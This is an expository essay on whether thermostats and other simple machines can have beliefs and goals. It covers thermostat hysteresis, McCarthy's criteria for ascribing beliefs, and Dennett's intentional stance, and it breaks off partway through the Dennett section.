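# Ascribing beliefs and goals to thermostats: McCarthy, Dennett and the intentional stance

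## What a thermostat does, and what it is to credit something with beliefs and goals

Philosophers of mind and computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether simple machines can have beliefs and goals, and their usual example is the household thermostat. The example is famous mostly because of John McCarthy and Daniel Dennett. McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that one can legitimately ascribe three beliefs and one goal even to a thermostat. Dennett, a philosopher, had begun in *Intentional Systems* (1971) to examine systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, and he later made successful prediction of this kind the criterion for having beliefs. To ascribe a belief or goal to something is to say that it has one, and the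 dispute is over when that is true and what makes it true.

### How the device works

A thermostat is part of a feedback system, which measures its own output and uses the measurement to adjust what it does next. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* (2017) opens with the example of a household furnace. The house is the process being controlled, and its temperature is the output. A sensor measures the temperature, a controller compares it with the temperature someone has chosen (the setpoint), and the furnace supplies heat. The thermostat contains both the sensor and the controller.

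In many older models the sensor is a strip of two metals bonded together, such as brass and steel. Brass expands by 18 or 19 millionths of its length for each degree Celsius and steel by roughly 11 to 12.5, so the strip bends as its temperature changes. In the usual arrangement, which UC Santa Barbara's *Bimetallic strip* describes, the strip forms a coil. One end connects to the mechanism for setting the temperature, and the free end sits near an electrical contact. As the room cools, the free end moves until it touches the contact and closes the circuit, which starts the furnace. When the room warms up, the strip pulls away and the furnace stops. The strip's curve changes with the temperature, but the thermostat contains no sentence about the temperature.

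A switch with a single threshold would work badly. With the room hovering at exactly 20 degrees, the furnace would flick on and off every few seconds, which engineers call chattering. The cure is a band around the setpoint in which nothing changes. Engineers call this hysteresis, and IEEE Control Systems Magazine's *Ask the Experts* (2007) gives the prevention of chattering as its purpose in a thermostat. The university course page *Relay Control* states the rule exactly. Write T for the measured temperature, S for the setpoint and d for the distance from the setpoint to either edge of the band:

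- if T is at or below S − d, the furnace is on;
- if T is at or above S + d, the furnace is off;
- if T lies between the two, the furnace stays as it was.

Let S be 20 degrees Celsius and d be 1 degree, so that the furnace comes on at 19 and goes off at 21. Real home thermostats usually have a narrower band, with d between half a degree and one degree Fahrenheit. Suppose that on a cold evening a room in a well-insulated house loses a degree every 40 minutes with the furnace off and gains a degree every 10 minutes with it on. At six o'clock the room is at 20.5 degrees and the furnace is off.

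| Time | Room | Furnace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18:00 | 20.5 °C | off |
| 18:20 | 20.0 °C | off |
| 19:00 | 19.0 °C | comes on |
| 19:10 | 20.0 °C | on |
| 19:20 | 21.0 °C | goes off |
| 20:40 | 19.0 °C | comes on |
| 21:00 | 21.0 °C | goes off |

The cycle then repeats every 100 minutes until someone turns the dial or the weather changes. The room is at 20 degrees at both 18:20 and 19:10, but the furnace is off the first time and on the second, because inside the band whether it runs depends on which edge the room temperature reached last. So the system retains a single on-or-off fact about its past.

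One of the textbook's authors renovated his kitchen and put the new ovens against a wall with the thermostat on its other side. Now, when dinner bakes on a cold day, the ovens warm the thermostat's strip, the furnace stays off, and his study and most of the house get cold unless he resets the dial. Almost anyone would say that the thermostat "thinks" the house is warm. An engineer can also say, without mentioning thinking, that the temperature at the sensor no longer matches the temperature the owner cares about. Strictly, the strip responds correctly to its own temperature, and there is an error only if its state is supposed to be about the house. The wider dispute is about whether saying that the thermostat "thinks" adds anything true to the engineer's description.

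### What makes a belief succeed, and what makes a desire succeed

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. This covers ordinary beliefs, such as that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey, as well as weighty ones, such as that God exists. Philosophers use "desire" just as broadly, so goals and wants count as desires.

Suppose Ruth believes that a window is shut and Tom wants it to be shut, but it is open. Ruth is mistaken and ought to change her mind, while Tom is not mistaken but has a reason to close the window. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be and false otherwise, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it and unsatisfied otherwise. Philosophers call this a difference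 in "direction of fit". Beliefs resemble statements in this respect, and desires resemble commands.

The literal meaning of the comparison is less clear, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out two readings. On the first, beliefs ought to match the world and the world ought to match desires. On the second, which is causal, the world tends to bring about true beliefs, and desires tend to bring about a world that satisfies them. The choice matters for machines because a thermostat fits the causal reading easily, since a cold room moves the strip and the dial setting leads to a room near 20 degrees. The "ought" reading is harder to apply, because it requires explaining in what sense a bent piece of metal ought to match the room, and whether that "ought" comes from anything except the wishes of the people who made and bought the thermostat.

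We usually explain what people do by citing a belief and a desire together. "She took the umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry" needs both, since a woman who expected rain but enjoyed getting wet would leave the umbrella at home. The explanation also assumes she believes that umbrellas keep water off. We can predict what people will do in the same way. If you know that Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard she will be at the party tonight, you will predict that he stays away. You can do this without knowing anything about his brain or which excuse he will find.

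Because beliefs and desires produce behaviour together, no belief leads to a particular behaviour by itself. What a person does about the rain depends on what else she believes and wants, so a definition of "believes it will rain" in terms of her behaviour has to mention other beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) traces this point back at least to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who used it in 1957 against attempts to define beliefs as tendencies to behave in certain ways.

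Defining desire leads to the same circle. The simplest theory that ties desire to action holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. By that test, the thermostat desires a room near 20 degrees. But a woman with a stutter is disposed to act in ways that make her stutter, and nobody thinks she wants to. Many philosophers therefore prefer a stricter version, on which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one *believes* are likely to bring it about. On this version, the thermostat wants a warm room only if it also has beliefs about what will warm it.

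Wanting something usually involves more than a disposition to act. If Nora wants tea, she will tend to make some, but she will also find the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, and she will keep thinking about it. Philosophers who tie desire to action think these feelings and thoughts commonly accompany desire. Others think desire consists in one or more of them, so for them a thermostat's switching is the wrong kind of evidence that it wants anything.

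### Three views of what a belief is

Go back to the woman with the umbrella and ask what makes it true that she believes it will rain.

**Realism** about beliefs is the view that whether she believes it will rain is an objective fact about her, regardless of how others interpret her. In *True Believers*, Dennett describes this view by comparing the question to whether a person has a particular virus. An observer can make an educated guess, and the guess is right or wrong. Stronger versions of realism hold that the belief is an inner state, a representation in her mind or brain with the content that it will rain, which she can use to draw conclusions and make plans. According to the Stanford entry on belief, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this stronger picture. It fits the common view that her belief and her desire together caused her to pick up the umbrella.

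**Interpretationism** instead holds that a person believes it will rain if crediting her with that belief, among others, is part of a good way of making sense of her behaviour as a whole. Dennett compares this to whether a person has style or talent, which a blood test can't settle. In the encyclopedia's example, Heddy boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions. These actions have little in common physically, but they all make sense for someone who believes a hurricane may be coming. For the interpretationist, fitting such a pattern is all there is to having the belief. Dennett accepts the awkward consequence that if two incompatible interpretations fit a person equally well, there may be no fact about which of them is right.

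**Instrumentalism** treats talk of a person's beliefs as a tool for predicting her, which need not describe anything further. Hard instrumentalists deny that beliefs exist and keep the talk because it is useful. Soft instrumentalists hold that beliefs are real, but in a thinner sense than people suppose. The encyclopedia compares beliefs in this sense to the equator. No red stripe runs through the Congo, but it is still true that the country lies on the equator. The entry counts Dennett's view as of 1991 as soft instrumentalism and also names him as a leading interpretationist, so these labels overlap. He also insists that the patterns in people's behaviour are perfectly objective, which makes him a realist in the weaker sense.

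All three views let us keep explaining why people carry umbrellas as we always have, so we need an unusual case to show how they differ. The encyclopedia gives the example of Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and settles in the United States as a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic Party activist. His behaviour is normal in every way. Suppose we then learn that nothing inside him resembles a stored representation of anything. A realist of the stronger kind must conclude that Rudolfo does not believe that a field goal is worth three points. The interpretationist sees no reason to stop crediting him with that belief. The discovery changes nothing for the hard instrumentalist, who only ever treated talk of Rudolfo's beliefs as a way of predicting what he would do.

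### Why so small a device became a test case

Rudolfo behaves like a believer, but we don't know how he works inside. We know exactly how a thermostat works, and it does very little, so ignorance of the mechanism can't explain a disagreement about what it believes. McCarthy discussed thermostats for roughly this reason. He granted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, but thought its simplicity made clearer what an ascription involves. He also admitted that he meant the example partly as a provocation.

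Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives an example in which the thermostat closes the switch at noon because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would help. This explanation has the same grammatical form as the umbrella one, and Bennett uses it to lead up to an objection. John Searle, a philosopher and long-time critic of claims about machine minds, found the idea that a thermostat has beliefs funny. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls it his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims made for the computer, and says that he admires McCarthy's courage.

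The thermostat example raises a difficulty for both sides. If a thermostat has beliefs and wants, then very little is needed to have them. A refrigerator would have them too, and it would hardly be news that a far more capable machine does. If a thermostat has none, then anyone who expects some machines to have minds must say what it lacks, and this must be something that people have and a larger machine could acquire.

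Philosophers have proposed many conditions for having beliefs or goals. Galen Strawson holds that a desire for anything requires consciousness. Fred Dretske considered marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which in the northern hemisphere steer them down towards deeper water and away from oxygen that is toxic to them. He called the magnets a system for representing direction, but denied that the bacteria have full-fledged beliefs, because those require an integrated set of such systems that the organism has acquired partly through learning. A thermostat, which has one strip and doesn't learn, would fail this test too. But Dretske thought that exactly how rich the set must be depends on where we draw the boundary of a word, and that no deep fact settles it.

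That concession raises the question of whether wanting comes in degrees. There may be a scale from the thermostat through the bacterium and the dog to a human being, on which each wants things a little more fully than the one before, or wanting may begin at some point, with nothing below it wanting anything. Degrees of wanting in this sense are different from strength of desire. A dieter may want ice cream more than she wants to lose weight, but she is fully a creature with wants, whichever desire is stronger. The thermostat's goal has no strength in this sense, because the thermostat has no other goal to compete with it.

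A further question is whether a goal is only a convenience for whoever is predicting the behaviour. An engineer can predict what a thermostat will do without ascribing a goal to it, because she understands the switch. Dennett recounts a related objection from Robert Nozick in a passage reproduced on Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*. Nozick imagined Martians so clever that they understand people as well as good engineers understand simple thermostats. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone, without supposing that he wanted to buy shares. If the thermostat has no real goal because an engineer can manage without mentioning one, the Martians seem entitled to say the same of the stockbroker.

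## McCarthy's case for the thermostat's three beliefs and one goal

McCarthy was trying to build intelligent programs that could reason about what other machines know, and thermostats interested him as the simplest case of a machine with beliefs. A program that plans trips, for example, has to work out what travel agents and airline reservation computers know, so it needs a rule for when a machine can be said to know something. People who use such programs need one too. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy asks when a customer may properly say of a computer that it knows she wants a seat to Boston and could give her one, but won't.

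McCarthy considers it *legitimate* to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is *useful* when it helps us understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair or improve it. If you hear that your sister thinks the room is too cold, you learn something about her state and can guess that she may turn up the heating. If you learn the corresponding things from hearing the same words about a thermostat, the ascription is legitimate, whether or not you needed it.

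McCarthy thinks ascription is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, and most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely. So he can consistently call the thermostat's beliefs legitimate and also nearly useless. He adds that ascribing mental qualities is perhaps never logically required, even for humans. His argument is weakest where it relies on the phrase "the same information", which he doesn't explain. Critics such as Searle deny that a machine's states count as beliefs, whatever information the word "belief" conveys about them. McCarthy also considers each mental quality separately, and he declines to argue with anyone who says a machine must do something more before it can have any of them.

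### Reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program we can read

Suppose we have the complete listing of a program. The listing fixes what the program will do in any environment, and we could find out by simulating both, without any concept of belief. McCarthy still gives six reasons for ascribing beliefs to it:

- We may know the program but be unable to see what state it is in now, and what we can find out about that state may be easiest to express as beliefs and goals.
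- A simulation may run a billion times too slowly, or we may lack the facts about the environment that it needs, while we can work out the effects of an ascribed belief without any computer.
- Ascribing beliefs may let us derive general statements about the program's behaviour that no finite number of simulations could give us.
- The beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the listing.
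- They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, so a programmer can diagnose a fault as a false belief and only then look for the code that caused it.
- The difference between two programs may be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe.

McCarthy's example is a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. A user complains that the system won't run his job. Perhaps the system believes that he doesn't want to run, has just run, or has used up his quota. A programmer can often test each of these explanations while knowing surprisingly little about how the system works internally.

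McCarthy calls all six reasons epistemological, meaning that they come from limits on what we can find out and calculate. Someone who thinks beliefs are only a tool for prediction could accept all of them. McCarthy similarly claims, without proof, that imaginary robots in the grid world of Conway's Game of Life would need to ascribe purposes and beliefs to one another even if they knew the complete physics of their world.

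McCarthy also notes that the beliefs and goals we ascribe to people always form an incomplete system, which doesn't fully predict behaviour even if the mechanism underneath is deterministic. The levels of description in a computer are different. They run from transistors up through logic circuits and machine instructions to programming languages, and a user at one of the upper levels can forget about the lower ones because the quantities at her own level completely determine what happens there.

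### A rule for one machine, and a test for rules

McCarthy's basic notation is B(s,p), which is true when a machine in state s believes the sentence p. We choose the language of these sentences for our convenience. The machine need not contain them in any form, so the same notation can cover dogs, corporations and thermostats.

His thermostat works like the one in the earlier example, switching a degree either side of the setting. The simplest B ascribes belief in only three sentences. With the dial at 20 degrees, and the device working properly:

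- at 19 degrees or below, it believes "The room is too cold";
- at 21 degrees or above, it believes "The room is too hot";
- in between, it believes "The room is OK".

McCarthy also ascribes to the thermostat the goal "The room should be OK". Since B depends on the device's state, not the room's, the thermostat can be wrong. For example, ovens on the other side of the wall can make it believe that a cold house is OK.

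We can write a rule like this for any machine whose structure we know, but it covers only that machine. A general rule would have the form B(W,M,s,p), where M could be any machine and W the world it is in, and would tell us directly what M believes. McCarthy thinks such a rule is impossible. He doesn't prove this, but his other remarks suggest why. We can't base the rule on behaviour, because one mental state can block the effects of another. For example, I may think you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so. We can't base it on physical make-up either, because any information processor built from relays could equally be built from neurons. He also discusses the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that we could know the whole physical structure of an artificial man and still be unable to define his mental states physically. McCarthy took this to show that beliefs have no *first-order*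 definition, meaning a rule that applies directly to things like states and sentences.

A *second-order* definition applies to the rules themselves. McCarthy writes β(W,M,B) for the claim that B is a "good" notion of belief for machine M in world W. "Good" means that B gives M the beliefs we would expect it to have, even if those beliefs are false. We therefore judge a whole set of beliefs at once, and count M as believing a particular sentence if every reasonably good B ascribes that belief to M. McCarthy conjectured that many philosophical arguments against reducing mental concepts to physics would turn out to be sketches of arguments that these concepts need second-order definitions.

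McCarthy thought it improbable that two very different rules would both count as good, and he argued this by analogy with cryptograms. Someone solving a cryptogram guesses a cipher that turns the scrambled text into a sensible message. She doesn't prove that her solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the text is very short. In this analogy, β is the general idea of a cipher and B is the particular cipher used. In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) cites Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on how improbable a rival solution is when the key is much shorter than the information in the message. McCarthy compares the chance that a chemistry book is also a novel in another language to the chance that all the air molecules rush away from a philosopher's nose.

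McCarthy (1989), in *Review of three books by Daniel Dennett*, gives Shannon's formula, U = log₂K / R. K is the number of possible keys, R is the redundancy of the language in bits per letter, and U is roughly the length of text beyond which only one solution should remain. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has 26! keys, or about 88 bits. English has around 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, so U is about 28 letters. The 1986 letter includes a 30-letter French sentence, "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" (the prisoner is dead, he said nothing), that has a second solution. McCarthy leaves that solution as a puzzle, but the letter m occurs only once, so it can be changed to f, which makes the prisoner strong (*fort*).

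Like a very short cryptogram, a thermostat can be interpreted in more than one way. In the letter, McCarthy claims a single interpretation only for "reasonably elaborate" robots, and he offers two for the thermostat. Under the second, the device has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He says it isn't clear which interpretation is better, though the second suits anyone who wants to consider errors in the thermometer. When the room is at 18 degrees and the thermostat is set to 20, both interpretations ascribe the belief that the room is too cold, since under the second it is an obvious consequence of "It is 18 degrees" and "It should be 20". That belief therefore passes McCarthy's test for a single belief, but the belief that it is 18 degrees does not, because only the second interpretation ascribes it.

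### The thermostat and the seven criteria

McCarthy lists seven things that make a B good.

A machine's beliefs should include sufficiently obvious consequences of some of its other beliefs. The thermostat meets this condition trivially, because none of McCarthy's three sentences follows from the others. If our language for it included the word "not", we would have to add that a thermostat which believes the room is too cold also believes that it is not too hot.

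Beliefs should also change in a reasonable way as the state changes. New beliefs should follow from old ones or come from messages or observations, and beliefs shouldn't change too rapidly. All the thermostat's beliefs come from observation, and they change four times in each 100-minute cycle of the earlier example.

We should prefer to ascribe sets of beliefs that are as consistent as possible. Logicians count a set as either consistent or not, but McCarthy expects that we will sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines and people, and he hopes that they will be consistent in at least some areas. The thermostat has one belief at a time, so its beliefs can't contradict each other.

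The most important criterion for wanting concerns action. McCarthy suggests treating the machine's beliefs of the form "It would be good if ..." as goals. We can then require the machine to be somewhat rational, meaning that "it does what it believes will achieve its goals". The more of its behaviour we can explain this way, the better our choice of B. He says only that the thermostat's beliefs lead to action in accordance with the goal. This is a weaker claim, because a device that does what it *believes* will warm the room needs a belief about what warms rooms, and McCarthy expressly gives the thermostat no beliefs beyond the three.

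McCarthy's criterion for communication is that a machine's assertions should be among its beliefs, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. This hardly applies to the thermostat's messages to the furnace, since he counts them as commands and leaves commands out of his discussion. As for introspection, we will sometimes want to ascribe to a machine beliefs about its own beliefs, such as a belief that it doesn't know how to fly to Boston. The thermostat may believe that the room is too hot, but it has no beliefs about its own beliefs.

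The last criterion is economy. If one rule ascribes all the beliefs that another ascribes to the same machine and some more, but accounts for no additional state changes or outputs, we should prefer the rule that ascribes fewer. A stone never changes and does nothing, so we should prefer the rule that ascribes no beliefs to it. Economy also rules out ascribing to the thermostat a belief about who won the battle of Waterloo. But it doesn't rule out the three beliefs, because a rule that ascribed none would leave the thermostat's messages to the furnace unexplained.

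Real stones do warm up in the sun, though, and a rule could credit a warm stone with the belief that it is hot. Economy alone doesn't clearly rule this out, since McCarthy also wants to treat changes of internal state as changes of belief where that is reasonable. But the stone has no behaviour that a goal would help to explain. This may also be why McCarthy finds it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, although they are more complex than thermostats. He says the same is perhaps true of a computer's basic hardware without its program, and concludes that having beliefs is not primarily a matter of complexity.

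A B is also more economical if it covers a whole family of machines rather than a single one. McCarthy finds some benefit here in ascribing beliefs to thermostats, because "believes the room is too cold" applies across thermostats that measure and represent temperature by different mechanisms.

McCarthy concedes that all these criteria are vague and thinks they should stay rather vague. But suppose a designer builds a program that stores sentences and reasons from them. If some entirely different set of beliefs met the criteria as well as the stored sentences did, McCarthy would conclude that something was wrong with the criteria.

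### What the beliefs leave out about the furnace

Here is what McCarthy's rule gives for part of the cold evening in the earlier example:

| Time | Room | Thermostat's belief | Message sent | Furnace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18:20 | 20 °C | OK | none | off |
| 19:00 | 19 °C | too cold | "too cold" | comes on |
| 19:10 | 20 °C | OK | none | on |
| 19:20 | 21 °C | too hot | "too hot" | goes off |
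| 20:00 | 20 °C | OK | none | off |

We can predict every message from the thermostat's belief and goal. But to know whether the furnace is burning, we also need to know the last message, because the thermostat has the same belief and goal at 18:20 and at 19:10. McCarthy accepts this, and says that the device has no opinion about whether the heat is on or off.

Whether the omission is a fault depends on what we count as the thermostat's output. If the thermostat sends a message at each edge of the band and the furnace then carries on by itself, the three beliefs account for everything the thermostat does. But in many real thermostats the output is an electrical contact that stays closed until the room is warm enough, and the three beliefs don't explain whether it is open or closed within the band. Adding the belief "The heat is on" would account for more behaviour, so economy would no longer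 be a reason to leave it out. The number of beliefs the thermostat has therefore depends partly on where we draw the boundary between it and the furnace.

### A stuck valve and some cut wires

McCarthy's house had thermostats upstairs and downstairs that controlled the flow of hot water to each area, and another that controlled when the furnace heated the water. Once, when it was too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. The controller had tried to turn off the flow but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. The plumber came once to find the trouble and again with a new valve. In the meantime the family turned off the whole system, let the house cool, and then let both parts warm up together.

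An engineer could describe the same possibilities as two faulty sensors and a faulty valve, so the story doesn't show that anyone needs the word "believed". Still, McCarthy was careful about what he ascribed to the system. It couldn't turn off the water, but he saw no reason to say that it *knew* it couldn't. It was physically capable of doing what the family did, but it had neither "the knowledge" nor "the will". A better system would know whether its attempts had succeeded, report the failures and adapt to them.

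In a second example, someone has cut the wires between a thermostat and its furnace. McCarthy would still say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help us repair it. This is harder to reconcile with his criteria, since the device no longer affects the temperature. He offers the "excuse" that we are entitled to distinguish in our language between a broken temperature control system and a mere collection of parts. Whether the thermostat knows anything then depends partly on how we choose to classify it.

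He makes a similar concession about the content of the beliefs. A thermostat can believe that the room is too cold without understanding the concept "too cold", because the structure of that sentence belongs to our language, not to the device. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), McCarthy quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and make the bed too cold. He says most people don't need the word to understand a thermostat, but the manufacturer was probably right that it would help some people. In a later draft of the paper, he adds that the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks.

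### Beliefs that exist only within a theory

McCarthy argues that many perfectly good concepts have meaning only within an approximate theory, and that we can't define them more precisely than the theory permits. This is his reply to the worry that a belief may not be a fact about the machine if it depends on our language and classifications.

He illustrates this with two ski instructors. One says that a pupil wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees. The other disagrees, saying the pupil fell because he didn't put his weight on his downhill ski. They watch a film and agree that the first was right. They can settle the matter because they share a theory of skiing in which a skier can change the bend of his knees and the placement of his weight independently. Neither has to imagine a complete alternative world, as much like ours as possible, in which the pupil shifted his weight.

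The formal version is a theory with three quantities, x, y and z, and a fourth, u = f(x,y,z), where f(1,1,1) = 3 and f(2,1,1) = 5. Suppose x, y and z are all 1. Within the theory, "if x were 2, u would be 5" is true, because we change x and leave y and z alone. In the world, changing x may change the others too, so someone could object that if x were 2 then y would be 3, and u might not be 5.

The same goes for "If the thermostat had believed the room was OK, it wouldn't have sent for heat". Within the theory of beliefs and goals, we change the belief and keep the goal, and the sentence is true. In the physical world, we would have to straighten the metal strip a little by warming the room, warming only the strip or fitting a different one, and each of these would have its own further effects. McCarthy thinks concepts such as deliberate action can seem to vanish if we insist on defining them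 in terms of complete states of the world. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), his notes on a later paper of Dennett's, he calls this insistence a "Socratic inquisition" and says it leads some people to regard ordinary words as meaningless.

McCarthy separates questions within a theory, which have definite answers, from the question of whether to accept the theory. The ski instructors can justify their theory with film and years of lessons. Someone who rejects the theory of beliefs for thermostats can still agree with everything McCarthy says within it.

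### Starting the number system with zero

McCarthy kept returning to an analogy with numbers to justify including thermostats in a theory of belief. In the 1979 notes he complains that Dennett's criteria for having beliefs are too strong, and compares them to starting the number system with 2 to convince sceptics that numbers make sense. In the draft of May 1983, the thermostat is like the number one, "a simple limiting case", and a stone is like zero. He concedes that if there were only thermostats, we wouldn't bother with the concept of belief, just as we wouldn't bother with numbers if every set had one member. In *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines*, his notes from July 1983, he imagines someone arguing that you can't count nothing and don't need to count a single thing. Mathematicians still found that the number system works best with zero and one included.

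The comparison with zero shows that a trivial example can still belong in a theory, but arithmetic needs zero because 5 − 5 would otherwise have no answer. McCarthy doesn't name anything in a theory of belief that would similarly fail without thermostats. His closest argument is a series of cases with no obvious place to stop. He imagines a future thermostat that knows each family member's preferences and compromises between them. A person in an uncomfortable room might suppose that it is trying to do the right thing but the valve is stuck, that it is keeping the room hot in case Grandpa comes in, or that it has confused her with Grandpa. A child who couldn't read the manual could still understand these explanations. If they are legitimate, it is hard to say which simpler thermostat should be the first to have no beliefs.

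### How McCarthy differs from Dennett's 1971 paper

McCarthy says that Dennett's *Intentional Systems* expresses views very similar to his own about why we ascribe mental qualities to machines. He says they differ in emphasis. Dennett defends the general claim that we may ascribe such qualities, while McCarthy wants criteria for ascribing particular ones to particular machines.

This difference leads Dennett and McCarthy to disagree about chess computers. Dennett advises an opponent to predict the computer's reply by working out the best move given its goals and its information, which might include the relative powers of knights and bishops or the opponent's fondness for exchanging them. McCarthy thought this credited the programs of the 1970s with too much. They had beliefs about particular positions but almost no general beliefs about chess. No program could represent the thought that Black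 has a backward pawn (one that has fallen behind its neighbours) and that White might cramp Black's position by attacking it. McCarthy thought this lack explained many of the programs' weaknesses, so listing what a machine does not believe can be as informative as listing what it does believe.

McCarthy and Dennett also differ over logic. Dennett imagines a mouse that sees a cat to its left and goes right. We can say that the mouse believes "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left", or that it follows a rule leading from the sight of the cat to turning right. Dennett leaves us free to choose because our predictions are the same either way. McCarthy distinguishes between believing a law of logic and merely using it. Believing one requires a language that can express sentences about sentences, and many programs of his time could draw inferences but could not reason about their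 ability to do so.

Given that distinction, McCarthy could say that his thermostat *uses* the fact that furnaces warm rooms without believing it, which would explain why that belief seemed to be missing. The thermostat's action would then accord with its goal, but it would not, strictly, be doing what it believes will achieve that goal. On Dennett's account, we could add the missing belief or replace it with a rule, and we would predict the same behavior.

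## Dennett's intentional stance and where the thermostat falls in it

McCarthy's rules specify which sentences a machine believes in each of its states, whereas Dennett starts from a person who wants to predict what an object will do. The person can do this in different ways, only one of which involves attributing beliefs and desires to the object. Dennett thinks only the success of that method could confirm that the beliefs exist.

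### One alarm clock, predicted three ways

To predict what a new alarm clock set for seven will do at that hour, you could take it apart, measure the voltages and apply the laws of physics. This is the **physical stance**. A cook also takes it when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In principle it always works, but few people could use it on a clock. If someone pumped the clock full of liquid helium, though, only the physical stance would help.

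You take the **design stance** when you assume that an object is an alarm clock and will do what alarm clocks are designed to do. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett imagines doing this with a digital alarm clock he has never seen before. After a glance at its buttons and display, he can rely on it to wake him in time for a train without knowing what is inside. This shortcut requires two extra assumptions: that the clock has the design he supposes and that it won't malfunction.

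The **intentional stance** treats the alarm clock as a servant that you have told when to wake you. It can perceive when that time has come, and once it believes the time is now, it will wake you as promised. Predicting the clock's behavior this way is quicker than the other methods but riskier, because it assumes that the clock is rational as well as in working order. Dennett concedes that an alarm clock is so simple that we don't strictly need to think of it this way, though we might explain it to a child like that.

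We have much more reason to take the intentional stance towards a chess computer. According to *Intentional Systems*, the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent can instead list the legal moves, usually several dozen, and expect the machine to play the best one. She may not be sure which is best, but she can almost always narrow the list to four or five. When only one move avoids disaster, she can predict it very confidently, whatever the machine is made of. Dennett remarks that she can also refuse to think this way and "accept its checkmates". She can change stances without contradicting herself, taking the design stance when she wants to improve the program and the physical stance when the computer breaks down.

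McCarthy thought the stances needed some refinement, since we don't always have to go back to physics to predict how a faulty system will behave. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, he points out that a clock that runs slow is malfunctioning, yet we can allow for the error and predict when it will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or transistors. Similarly, we can often predict people's mistakes from a false belief or from stubbornness about some minor aim.

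### What a system ought to believe and want

Dennett gives the steps of the intentional stance in this order:

1. Decide to treat the object as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same considerations.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

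The "ought" means what would be reasonable for something in that position, not what is morally required. For beliefs, the working rule is to ascribe all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience has made available to it. If a man was awake and watching while someone loaded a gun, we won't easily accept that he didn't know it was loaded. But we don't suppose he knows the ratio of spectacle wearers to trouser wearers in the room, because he had no reason to care about it, even though he could have counted them.

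This rule ascribes slightly too much, because people forget things, and it leaves out their false beliefs. To ascribe a false belief, we need a special story that will consist mostly of true beliefs. A drinker who wrongly believes there is a snake on the next barstool also rightly believes that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake on it. Dennett estimates that the rule would cover more than nine tenths of anyone's beliefs if we had an agreed way of counting them, though he doubts we ever will have one.

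When ascribing desires, we begin with survival, freedom from pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. We don't usually ask why someone wants to avoid pain, for example. We then add desires for whatever the system believes to be the best means to these ends. Speech lets us ascribe more specific desires, such as a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette with half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. It can also make a desire look more exact than it was. A waiter who asked how many baked beans a customer wanted would be assuming a precision the desire probably never had. Dennett concludes that a belief or desire someone has put into words may be a poor model for the rest. If he is right, the absence of sentences inside a thermostat is not enough to show that it has no beliefs.

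We start by assuming that the system is ideally rational, so that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. We then revise downward, and in practice we need only the implications that matter to what it is about to do. *Intentional Systems* describes what we do when a prediction fails. We first suppose that the person didn't hear, or doesn't know English, or cares less about the outcome than we had thought. We question his overall rationality only after that. If the failures continue, we may give up the intentional stance and rely on what we have learned about his patterns of response, as an asylum attendant may do with a patient who obsessively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests.

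The intentional stance can yield surprisingly reliable predictions from very little information. Dennett would bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five, allowing for a few who mishear, are being difficult or make a slip of the tongue. He can predict this without knowing anything about their brains. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, emphasises that the stance is neutral about internal workings and recalls Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, each built to act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely copy Mary's, while Sally produces the same actions by a different kind of computation. From the intentional stance, Mary, Ruth and Sally all have the same beliefs and desires.

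### How the claim grew between 1971 and 1981

*Intentional Systems* defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can, "at least sometimes", explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. A system counted as one only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. Dennett thought it was a mistake to worry about whether a chess computer *really* has beliefs, because his definition didn't say that it does. We could call what we ascribe "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and make exactly the same predictions, so someone convinced that no computer believes anything could accept the definition.

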